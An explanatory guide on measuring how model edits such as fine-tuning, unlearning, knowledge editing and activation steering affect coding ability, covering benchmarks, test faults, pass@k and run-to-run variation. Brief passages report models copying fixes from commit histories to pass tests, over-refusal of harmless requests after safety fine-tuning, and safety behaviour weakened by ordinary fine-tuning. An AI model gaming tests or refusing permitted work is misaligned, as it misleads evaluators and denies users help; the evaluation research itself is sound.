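# Measuring side effects of model edits on general coding capability

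## Model edits, coding capability and what a side effect is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it reads a prompt and produces an answer. Developers and researchers often change the weights or activations after training, for example to add a skill, remove dangerous knowledge, correct a fact or change the tone of the answers. A deliberate change of this kind is an edit, and it turns an original model into an edited model. A side effect is any unintended change in behaviour or ability that the edit causes.

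An edit may disturb a model's programming ability. General coding capability is how well a model does programming tasks unrelated to the edit's target. People who edit a model usually test whether the edit achieved its purpose. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that broader shifts can accompany the intended one, and that a fixed set of benchmarks, with dimensions chosen beforehand, is badly suited to catching unexpected changes.

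### Four kinds of edit

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this method to train GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-hosting site GitHub. A model that had solved none of their test problems solved 28.8% of them after this training. Because updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so a layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size found in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 98,304 if B has four columns and A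 has four rows. B starts at zero, so the edited model begins as an exact copy of the original, and subtracting BA after training restores the original.

Unlearning aims to remove something a model has learned. It needs a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and usually a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. A crude method runs training in reverse on the forget set, which makes the model's predictions there worse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents RMU, a method for removing knowledge useful for building weapons. Its training objective pushes the model's activations on forget texts away from their original values and keeps its activations on retain texts close to theirs. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower a model's score on hazardous biology questions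 without greatly lowering its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. MMLU doesn't require a model to write code, so this result doesn't show whether RMU affects coding ability.

Knowledge editing changes a single stored association. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced the ROME method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The editor picks a layer where the model appears to recall the fact and adds a rank-one matrix, a single column times a single row, to that layer's weights. The edit works in only one direction, so a model that has learned that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle needs a second edit to link the Space Needle back to Seattle. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied the same procedure to moral judgements. Such edits also have a use in programming, because models trained on old code keep recommending functions that software libraries have retired. In *What Was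 Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) describe an editing method that raises the probability of the current function `torch.linalg.svd` where the model would have written the deprecated `torch.svd`. They prefer unlearning, because it lowers the probability of the old call and leaves the model free to continue in any other way.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

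h′ = h + α n̄ v

where h is the activation at one chosen layer, v is a direction of length one, n̄ is a scale factor for that layer, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength. The direction often comes from a contrast. To make a model more concise, one runs it on prompts that call for brevity and on prompts that discourage it, then takes the difference between the average activations. Setting α to zero restores the original model. Where the vector goes also matters: Ong and colleagues add it at every token of the prompt and the answer, whereas *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) adds it only after the prompt, so that the model reads a programming problem undisturbed and the steering begins with the answer.

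### How far an edit spreads

Ideally, an edit would change its target and nothing else, a property called specificity. Liu and colleagues define it strictly, requiring the edited model to give exactly the same output as the original on any input unrelated to the target. For code, this is more than most users need, since two different programs can both be right. It is usually enough that the edited model produces working programs as often as before.

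There is plenty of reason to doubt that model edits affect only what they are meant to change. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that loses some chemistry knowledge when its biology knowledge is removed, because the two subjects share internal representations. It also describes models that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious advice in reply to questions that contained no code.

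Ong and colleagues steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. In between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested, steering towards one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the measurement method does not explain the result. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 steering and baseline methods and found that side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and that the aggregate metric hid this.

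None of this shows how model edits affect programming. The capability tests of Yang and colleagues, for instance, cover language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, but none requires the model to write a program.

### Scoring code by running it

In a typical coding problem, the model receives a function's name and arguments, along with a short description of what the function should do, and writes the body. An evaluation harness, the software that conducts the test, extracts the code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can do little harm. The harness then runs the problem's unit tests, which check the program's results on particular inputs. The program counts as correct only if it passes every test. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand to evaluate their models, contains 164 such problems with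 an average of 7.7 tests each.

Comparing the code with a reference solution is a poor substitute, because a problem has many correct solutions. When Chen and colleagues scored programs with BLEU, which measures similarity in wording, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. An automated judge that reads and scores the code can do even worse. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), the judge's score for one model fell by less than three points after further training, although most of the model's answers had become invalid code. Nearly all the invalid answers contained a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket, an error that an interpreter rejects immediately.

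Tests also have faults. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) corrected the defects in a benchmark of scientific programming, and every model it re-evaluated scored 29 to 40 points higher on the benchmark's subproblems. Faulty tests can hide differences in a before-and-after comparison even though both models face the same tests, because a defective problem that no model can pass cannot separate them. For example, GPT-5.5 solved two more main problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on the original benchmark and eight more on the corrected one.

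A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the probability that one sampled program passes the tests, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs does. Drawing exactly k programs and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

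pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples in which every program fails, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Suppose that n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5. Seven samples fail, and there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five of those seven, out of C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, or 0.3. It is tempting to take that 0.3 and calculate 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, but this gives 0.832, and Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased.

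Many evaluations use greedy decoding instead of sampling, so the model always takes the most probable next token. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that in its own tests this yields one deterministic program per problem, which makes pass@1 the share of problems solved. Greedy decoding takes little compute, but it cannot show whether an edit has narrowed the range of solutions a model produces. For example, an original model might solve each of two problems half the time, while the edited model always solves the first and never the second. Sampled pass@1 would be 50% for both models, but pass@10 would fall from 99.9% to 50%.

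### Skill, willingness and form

A model can fail a coding problem it has the skill to solve, by refusing or by writing a correct program in a form the harness cannot parse. Most harnesses record these failures the same way as incorrect programs, so the pass rate is the product of the share of problems the model attempts, the share of attempts the harness can parse, and the share of parsed attempts that pass, which is where coding skill mainly shows.

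An edit can greatly change a model's willingness to answer. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to resist adversarial prompts, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. The rate barely changed in a control run that used fine-tuning without the adversarial data. The requests were not programming problems, so the figures do not carry over directly to coding. But a model that passes 60% of the problems it attempts would score only 40% overall if it refused a third of the problems, even though its skill had not changed.

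The best-known case of a change in form comes from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of the model's code that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%. The code itself had become more correct, but the June version had begun to wrap it in the triple quotation marks that make code display neatly on a web page, and those marks are not valid Python.

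In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) used the episode to distinguish capability from behaviour. They wrote that fine-tuning can both elicit and suppress a capability that a model already has. They found the same confusion between capability and behaviour in the study's arithmetic test, which asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were. The March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in behaviour looked like a loss of capability. In their October 2023 slides, Narayanan and Kapoor ask more generally whether a score measures something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt.

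Scores on larger coding tasks depend on even more factors. SWE-bench tests whether a model can resolve real issues from existing Python projects. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) point out that performance on it depends on understanding the project, writing the repair, using tools, searching, and following a particular workflow and output format. They add that it is hard to identify what caused an improvement without deep analysis. A fall in the score is no easier to explain, and distinguishing lost skill from refusal or bad formatting requires reading the failed answers.

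### Why coding, and why safety work needs the check

Coding is a main use of these models. Chen and colleagues' work led directly to a product, GitHub Copilot, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that OpenAI has presented coding as one of the family's strengths across generations. Even HumanEval's short problems require language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and the model has to follow a specification exactly, so damage to reasoning or instruction following has a fair chance of showing up in the score. Evaluators score each answer by running the program, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

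Side effects on coding also matter for safety work because they can affect whether anyone uses an edit. If removing knowledge of biological weapons also makes a model a worse programmer, a company that sells a coding assistant has a reason to leave the knowledge in. This is an inference about incentives, but researchers already rank methods by both how much the model forgets and how well its other abilities are preserved. Liu and colleagues compared eight ways of unlearning deprecated functions. Some of the methods that produced the strongest forgetting also did the most damage to other behaviour. Gradient Difference, which ranked first overall, combined strong forgetting with better preservation of general code generation.

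A side effect can also put an earlier safety evaluation out of date. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school-level maths problems substantially weakened the safety behaviour of two models, so earlier safety tests would no longer have described them accurately. An unnoticed gain in coding ability could likewise invalidate a judgement that a model is too weak a programmer to write dangerous software, and an unnoticed loss could make it unreliable for finding flaws in other programs. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which presents its own weight-editing method, recommends testing edited models across diverse safety and capability measures.

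Before running any such test, the evaluator has to specify the edit, the original model, the kinds of programming to test, and the largest acceptable loss. Specifying the edit includes stating its strength, since a steering vector at twice the coefficient is a different intervention. The original model should be the exact version that the editor started from. The evaluator needs to name the kinds of programming because no single benchmark can measure general coding capability, which Shibaev and colleagues describe as a latent factor behind a model's performance across diverse programming tasks. The acceptable loss later becomes a margin in the statistical analysis, so the evaluator has to set it before anyone knows the result. For example, the evaluator might ask whether removing hazardous biology from a particular chat model with RMU lowers its pass@1 on short Python functions or on repairs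 to existing software by more than two percentage points from its level before the edit.

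## Choosing the coding tests

No single benchmark measures general coding capability, so an evaluator needs several tests. An edited model might write short Python functions as well as before but be worse at writing Rust, using libraries or repairing a large project. The usefulness of each test depends on which kind of programming it exercises and whether the original model's score leaves room for a change to show.

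### Short programs

HumanEval consists of short Python functions. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), which Google researchers published in 2021, is similar and gives a one-sentence description and three tests for each problem. Neither benchmark covers large projects, outside libraries or other languages, so they would not detect a loss of capability in those areas.

HumanEval and MBPP have so few tests per problem that wrong programs sometimes pass. EvalPlus (2023) keeps the problems and adds automatically generated inputs, giving about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP. Suppose an edited model starts writing programs that mishandle empty lists. Programs from both the original and edited models may pass HumanEval's own tests, while only the original model's programs pass the stricter HumanEval+. The EvalPlus harness runs the same programs against both sets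 of tests, so getting the stricter score takes almost no extra work.

MultiPL-E (2022) translates the prompts and tests of HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other programming languages. It can reveal damage confined to one language, which may occur after fine-tuning on Python alone. But the problems are the same, so a model that has memorized a Python solution can pass by translating it.

LiveCodeBench (2024) collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared. The problems require harder algorithms than HumanEval but almost no knowledge of libraries. An evaluator can use the dates to keep only problems that appeared after the model's training data ends, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. The sixth release covers May 2023 to April 2025, so an evaluator testing a model trained in 2026 has to find newer problems.

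BigCodeBench (2024) tests practical knowledge that contest problems leave out. Its tasks call functions from 139 libraries, for jobs like analysing a table or drawing a chart. It suits edits that change what a model knows about libraries, such as the replacement of `torch.svd`. But the tests run against fixed library versions, so an edited model that has correctly learned a newer function can fail because the installed library doesn't contain it.

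In CRUXEval (2024), the model reads a short Python function instead of writing a program. It predicts the function's output for a given input, or finds an input that produces a given output. An edit that harms step-by-step reasoning should lower the model's score even if it can still reproduce familiar functions.

Autocomplete in a code editor needs a different test, because the model must fill a gap in existing code. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes infilling tests, which split a program into a beginning, a middle and an end, label the pieces with special markers, and have the model write the middle from the other two. HumanEval-Infilling, which OpenAI researchers published in 2022, does this with HumanEval's solutions. Infilling should be tested separately because Chang and colleagues found that instruction tuning often weakened it while improving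 instruction following. They also warn that many benchmarks strip surplus text and code from an answer before running it. This makes comparisons of skill fairer but hides a change that autocomplete users would notice, so an evaluator should keep the raw answers.

### Whole projects and terminals

In the tests so far, the model gives one answer and stops. A coding agent is a model inside a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each SWE-bench problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 Python projects, and the model receives the issue's text and the code from before the repair. The model's change passes only if it satisfies hidden tests for the issue and breaks none of the regression tests, which check that everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified is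 a subset that software engineers screened in 2024. The harder SWE-bench Pro adds Go, TypeScript and JavaScript to Python, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Terminal-Bench covers work at a command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task: a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. That study compared successive versions of its models using a single agent program, Terminus 2. Comparisons between an original and an edited model should also use the same program throughout, because a model's score can vary with the program. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2.

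Long tasks can amplify slight damage. If a task takes 50 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks, and one that gets 98% right finishes 36%. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in terminal tests often differ from developers' routine work, and that high scores may not reflect competence at that work.

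The following table gives each test's size and scoring. The last column is a rough judgement, based on published scores, of which models each test suits, being neither too easy nor too hard for them ("7B" means seven billion parameters).

| Test | Size | What counts as a pass | Models it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, MBPP | 164; 974, of which 500 form the usual test set | All unit tests pass | Small models, and 7B models without much code training |
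| HumanEval+, MBPP+ | 164; 378 | All of a much larger set of tests pass | About 1B to 30B |
| MultiPL-E | About 160 HumanEval problems per language | Translated unit tests pass | As HumanEval; somewhat larger models in rare languages |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 in release 6 | Hidden contest tests pass | 7B on easy problems; strong models only on the newest and hardest |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140, with a hard subset of 148 | Unit tests pass, 5.6 per task on average | 7B and well above |
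| CRUXEval | 800 functions, two questions each | The predicted value is right when the function runs | About 7B to 30B |
| HumanEval-Infilling | 1,033 single-line gaps, plus longer ones | The completed program passes its tests | Models trained to infill |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Issue tests and regression tests pass | Mid-range agents |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks | Issue tests and regression tests pass | Mid-range and strong agents, on sound tasks |
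| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Tests of the finished work pass | Frontier agents |

### Ceilings and floors

The same change in a model's ability moves its test score less when the score is near the top or bottom of the scale. Suppose an edit halves a model's odds of solving any problem, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the original model scores 50% on a test of 164 problems, the edited model scores 33% and solves about 55 problems instead of 82. If the original scores 98%, the edited model scores 96% and solves about 158 problems instead of 161. If the original scores 2%, the number solved drops from about three to two. An evaluator could easily mistake a loss of one or three problems for chance, but would be unlikely to mistake a loss of 27 for it.

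Even small models now approach the maximum score on the oldest tests. In its developers' 2024 results, the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 88% on HumanEval and 84% on HumanEval+, but 41% on BigCodeBench and 18% on recent LiveCodeBench problems. Short tasks can also fail to distinguish between stronger models. On SvelteBench, one developer's collection of small tasks for the web framework Svelte, 31 models tie at 100%.

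A harder test can separate models that score close together on an easier one, as Terminal-Bench shows. With the agent program Claude Code, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.1% and 78.9% on version 2.1, a gap of 4.2 points. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports 44.5% and 23.6% for the same pair, a gap of 20.9 points. The tasks in the newer version are different as well as harder, so the ceiling on version 2.1 probably explains only part of the difference.

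A test's ceiling can also be well below 100%. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, last updated in June 2026, describes that version as saturated, with a best score of 73.2%. Some of the tasks had faults that made models likely to fail regardless of skill. Scores rose again after repairs, and by October the top three models on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page had reached 86% to 88%. Version 4.0 has since replaced 2.1 and still has headroom. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2%.

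A test can be insensitive even when the original model averages near 50%, because the model may always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. A problem it never solves cannot show a loss. Evaluators can check for this by running the original model several times on every problem and counting the problems it solves on only some attempts. Terminal-Bench's maintainers use a similar check across models, and call a task saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. An evaluator who selects problems this way should then score the original model again on fresh attempts. Some problems will have been selected because of lucky successes, and reusing those successes would make the edited model look worse than it is.

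### Faults in the tests

A correct program can fail a coding test if the test or the problem description is faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that models tended to fail. The 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 outside the audit may contain more faulty ones.

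The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular implementation. One hidden test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description omits. For one mathematical problem, the original change fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

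OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark's tasks, and each reproduced details of some of the original repairs. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and repair, with exact line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. Reproducing a known repair can raise a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model stated in its written reasoning that the Django web framework had added it around version 4.1.

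OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer inspection. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A LessWrong contributor separately audited the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* and judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. OpenAI's count also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

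If the engineers were right, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 65.9%, yet the best models had reached 80.3%. Lenient tests were the main fault in another 9.4% of the tasks, which could raise the score to 75.3%. The last five points must come from tasks with hidden or misleading requirements, where a model passes by guessing well, remembering the real fix or finding it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

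Other faults appear only with time. When the Terminal-Bench (2026) team repaired version 2.0, it found nine tasks that had changed because they relied on outside software or services. Eight more allowed too little computing time or memory for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. An original model's score from last year may therefore be out of date even if the benchmark has kept its name. The team now numbers its versions to show users what to do after a change. If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, they must run the models again. If only the second changes, as from 4.0 to 4.1, they can regrade the old answers with the new tests.

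### Whether a flawed test can still compare two models

Comparing a model's scores before and after an edit can tolerate faults in the tests that would ruin an absolute measurement. If 30 of 100 tasks are impossible to pass, a ten-point loss on the other 70 still appears as a seven-point loss overall. There is some evidence that comparisons remain reliable despite such faults. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean the same order.

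That result is less reassuring for small effects. The scores did not all rise equally, so the faults had lowered some agents' scores more than others. A stable ranking of 19 assorted agents also doesn't show that a two-point difference between two nearly identical models is reliable. However, an original model and its edited version usually behave alike in most ways, so a fault is more likely to affect their scores similarly than those of two models from different companies.

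Memorised answers are a more serious problem, because an edit can change what the model remembers. For example, a model might solve 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them only because it remembers details of the published repairs. An unlearning method that disrupts the recall of exact text could erase half of those memories, lowering the score from 60% to 50% even though the model could program as well as before on new tasks. Memory can also conceal damage, since a model that has become worse at reasoning can still recite an answer it knows. A habit such as searching the commit history causes the same problem, because an edit that made the model search it less would lower the score without affecting the model's skill.

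To tell these cases apart, the evaluator can compare the drop in score on old, public problems with the drop on problems published after the model was trained. If scores fall only on the old problems, the model has probably lost memorized answers. If they fall equally on both, it has probably lost skill. The two groups need similar starting scores, because a ceiling or floor effect in one would distort the comparison. The evaluator can also ask both models OpenAI's memory questions and count how many repairs each can recite.

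A faulty benchmark can detect a large loss in coding ability if the original and edited models run the same version at the same time. But an unchanged score on it is poor evidence that the edit did no harm. A heavily memorised benchmark should never be the only test in the set.

### A set for a 7-billion-parameter open model

Suppose the edit removes knowledge of hazardous biology from a chat model of this size. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are a sensible base, because they take little compute and have many earlier results to compare against. BigCodeBench leaves more room for scores to rise or fall and tests library use. About 200 recent contest problems, mostly easy ones, guard against memorised answers. MultiPL-E in one common and one rarer language would show whether the edit harmed one more than the other, and CRUXEval's output questions test whether the model can still follow code. If people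 use the model for autocomplete, the set also needs an infilling test. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench would add little, because a 7B model would probably solve almost none of their tasks. The weakest model on Snorkel AI's October 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 11.2%.

All these tests are far from the edit's target. The edit is most likely to damage the model's ability to write harmless programs about biology, such as code that reads DNA sequence files or counts mutations, and public benchmarks contain few such tasks. The evaluator should write perhaps 100 of them, along with some ordinary chemistry and statistics tasks that are less closely related to the target. If performance drops only on the biology tasks, the side effects are limited to closely related subjects, which is the pattern that specificity measures for unlearning are meant to detect.

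With five to ten samples per problem, this set produces about 21,000 answers per model, or 8.5 million tokens at an assumed 400 tokens each. A rented GPU that generates 2,000 tokens a second would need a little over an hour. At two or three dollars an hour, that costs less than $10 per model, even allowing for the time to run the tests. A model that reasons at length before answering might use ten times as many tokens. Writing the 100 near-target problems will cost far more than running them.

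### A set for a frontier coding agent

If a developer fine-tunes a leading model to stop it from attacking computer systems, the model would score near the maximum on tests of short functions. The public part of the set should therefore be Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a few hundred of the newest, hardest contest problems. The other main part should be private. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a good example, built from 65 changes that the company's engineers had merged into their own code. Each change has hidden tests that pass with it and fail without it. Outsiders are unlikely to have published the answers, and the work resembles what the agent will do. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, whose 132 tasks are also private, also grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, but only evaluators with access can use it.

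Near-target tasks here would be defensive, such as repairing a vulnerability, tightening a server's settings or analysing the logs of an attack. The model may refuse some of them, so the evaluator has to record refusals separately. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* notes that some services switch to another model after a refusal. Unless the evaluator turns that feature off, the edited model's score will partly reflect the other model's work.

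Agents make this set much more expensive. Snorkel AI puts a full run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 at about $600 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $4,700 for Opus 5.5. A full run makes five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, so each attempt costs roughly $2 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $14 with Opus 5.5. If the private tasks cost as much, three attempts at each of 65 would add between $350 and $2,800. The contest problems might add $300, assuming 200 problems, three attempts, 20,000 tokens an answer and $25 per million tokens. Testing both the original and edited models would then cost between about $2,500 and $16,000, before any near-target tasks or repeat runs. A smaller model can be far cheaper, and Snowflake paid $0.24 an attempt with Haiku 5.5. Even at the highest price, the set has only 131 agent tasks, which is too few to reveal a loss of one or two points, so extra money is better spent on new tasks than on many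 more attempts at the same ones.

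## Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

A comparison is fair when the edit is the only difference between the two tests. Other things usually differ as well, and they can change a score by more than the one or two points an evaluator wants to detect. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published mathematics models under one standard setup. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. In the re-test, the original model averaged 28.7% over ten runs on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems, and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Scores for the same model varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 4.6 to 7.7 points, so the remaining gains were well within that variation.

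### The exact original

The evaluator should compare the edited model with the exact checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that the editor started from. Otherwise, differences that existed before the edit could be mistaken for side effects. Developers often release a base version, a chat version and later revisions under similar names, and their coding scores can differ by far more than a typical side effect. The evaluator should also test the original checkpoint afresh instead of copying a published score.

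Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe making this mistake. They fine-tuned open models from three companies to reason in Greek, and an early draft reported that one model's commonsense score had risen from 63.2 to 75.8. But the 63.2 came from another company's model. The fine-tuned model had scored 82.4 before training, so the reported gain of 12.6 points was actually a loss of 6.6.

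The original model should also go through the same saving, conversion and loading steps as the edited model. With LoRA, for example, the evaluator can merge an adapter whose correction is zero into the original and save the result. If the score changes, one of these steps caused it, for example by losing the chat template or converting the weights to a less precise number format.

### An identical harness

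The original and edited models need the same prompt template, stop rules, token limit, temperature, numerical precision and serving software (the program that runs the model and returns its answers). If any of these also differs, the evaluator cannot tell whether the edit or that difference changed the score.

It is easy to change the chat template between tests without noticing, because fine-tuned models often come with a new one. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that chat models scored lower when the harness left out the markers that normally surround a user's message. Testing the original model without its template would make it look weaker than it is, which could hide damage from the edit. Using the same template throughout matters more here than finding the one that gives the highest score.

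Stop rules and token limits can cut off an edited model's answers and make it look worse at coding than it is. For example, a harness might stop the model when it begins a second function, which cuts off an edited model that has started to write helper functions. Using the same rule for both models doesn't prevent this, so the harness should record why each answer ended.

Temperature can have a large effect on coding scores. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on two code-generation tests varied across temperatures with standard deviations of 8.9 and 8.4 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model. That suits a ranking of models, but for measuring side effects it is usually better to test the original and edited models at the same temperature, because people who install an edited model will probably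 keep their old settings. An evaluator who suspects that the edit has changed the best temperature can test both models at two or three values.

Hardware and software also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8% across five computing clusters, even after they averaged several runs. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

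The rule for extracting answers needs particular care because random errors harm a comparison more than strict grading does. If a strict rule rejects the same answers from both models, its effect largely cancels out. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Phantom Gains* against a common fallback in mathematics tests, which takes the last number in the text when the model gives no clearly marked answer. On unfinished answers, the number it picks is nearly random, so problems appear to be gained or lost by chance. A coding harness that guesses which part of an answer is the program could have the same fault.

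### Three sources of randomness

Even with the baseline and harness fixed, repeating the experiment can give a different score. When the model samples its answers, it chooses tokens partly at random. Inference, the computation that produces an answer, can vary slightly even when the model always takes the most probable token. Repeating an edit also produces a slightly different model, because the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights are usually random.

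Sampling is the easiest of these sources of variation to reduce. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each problem on a 164-problem test, the size of HumanEval, sampling alone would give its score a standard deviation of 3.9 points with one sample per problem and 1.2 points with ten. The variation is usually smaller because real models solve some problems almost always and others almost never. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests.

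### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but a model can still often produce different programs from the same prompt because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

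For every token, a language model adds up many floating-point numbers, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order of addition. Serving software saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch's size. The model can therefore score the possible next tokens slightly differently for the same prompt, depending on how many other prompts share its batch. If the top two tokens are almost tied, their order can reverse. The model then continues from a different text, and the rest of the program may change.

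Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects the token choices of a model with half a billion parameters. They ran the same texts twice individually and once in batches of 32. The two individual runs agreed on all 32,640 token choices, while batching changed 62 of them (0.19%). Every change happened where the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart. Even at this low rate, 53% of 400-token programs would contain at least one change if the changes were independent.

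Numerical precision affects how often batching changes a model's choices. In a separate comparison on one GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed 320 choices in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in float32. The first two are 16-bit formats, and bfloat16 keeps fewer digits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can also give different greedy answers in the two 16-bit formats on identical hardware. Testing the original model in one format and the edited model in the other would mix this difference with the effect of the edit.

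Evaluators who use a company's server usually cannot control the batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025, quoted in Willison, 2025) explains that the outputs of nearly all such services vary mainly because the batch size changes with the server's load.

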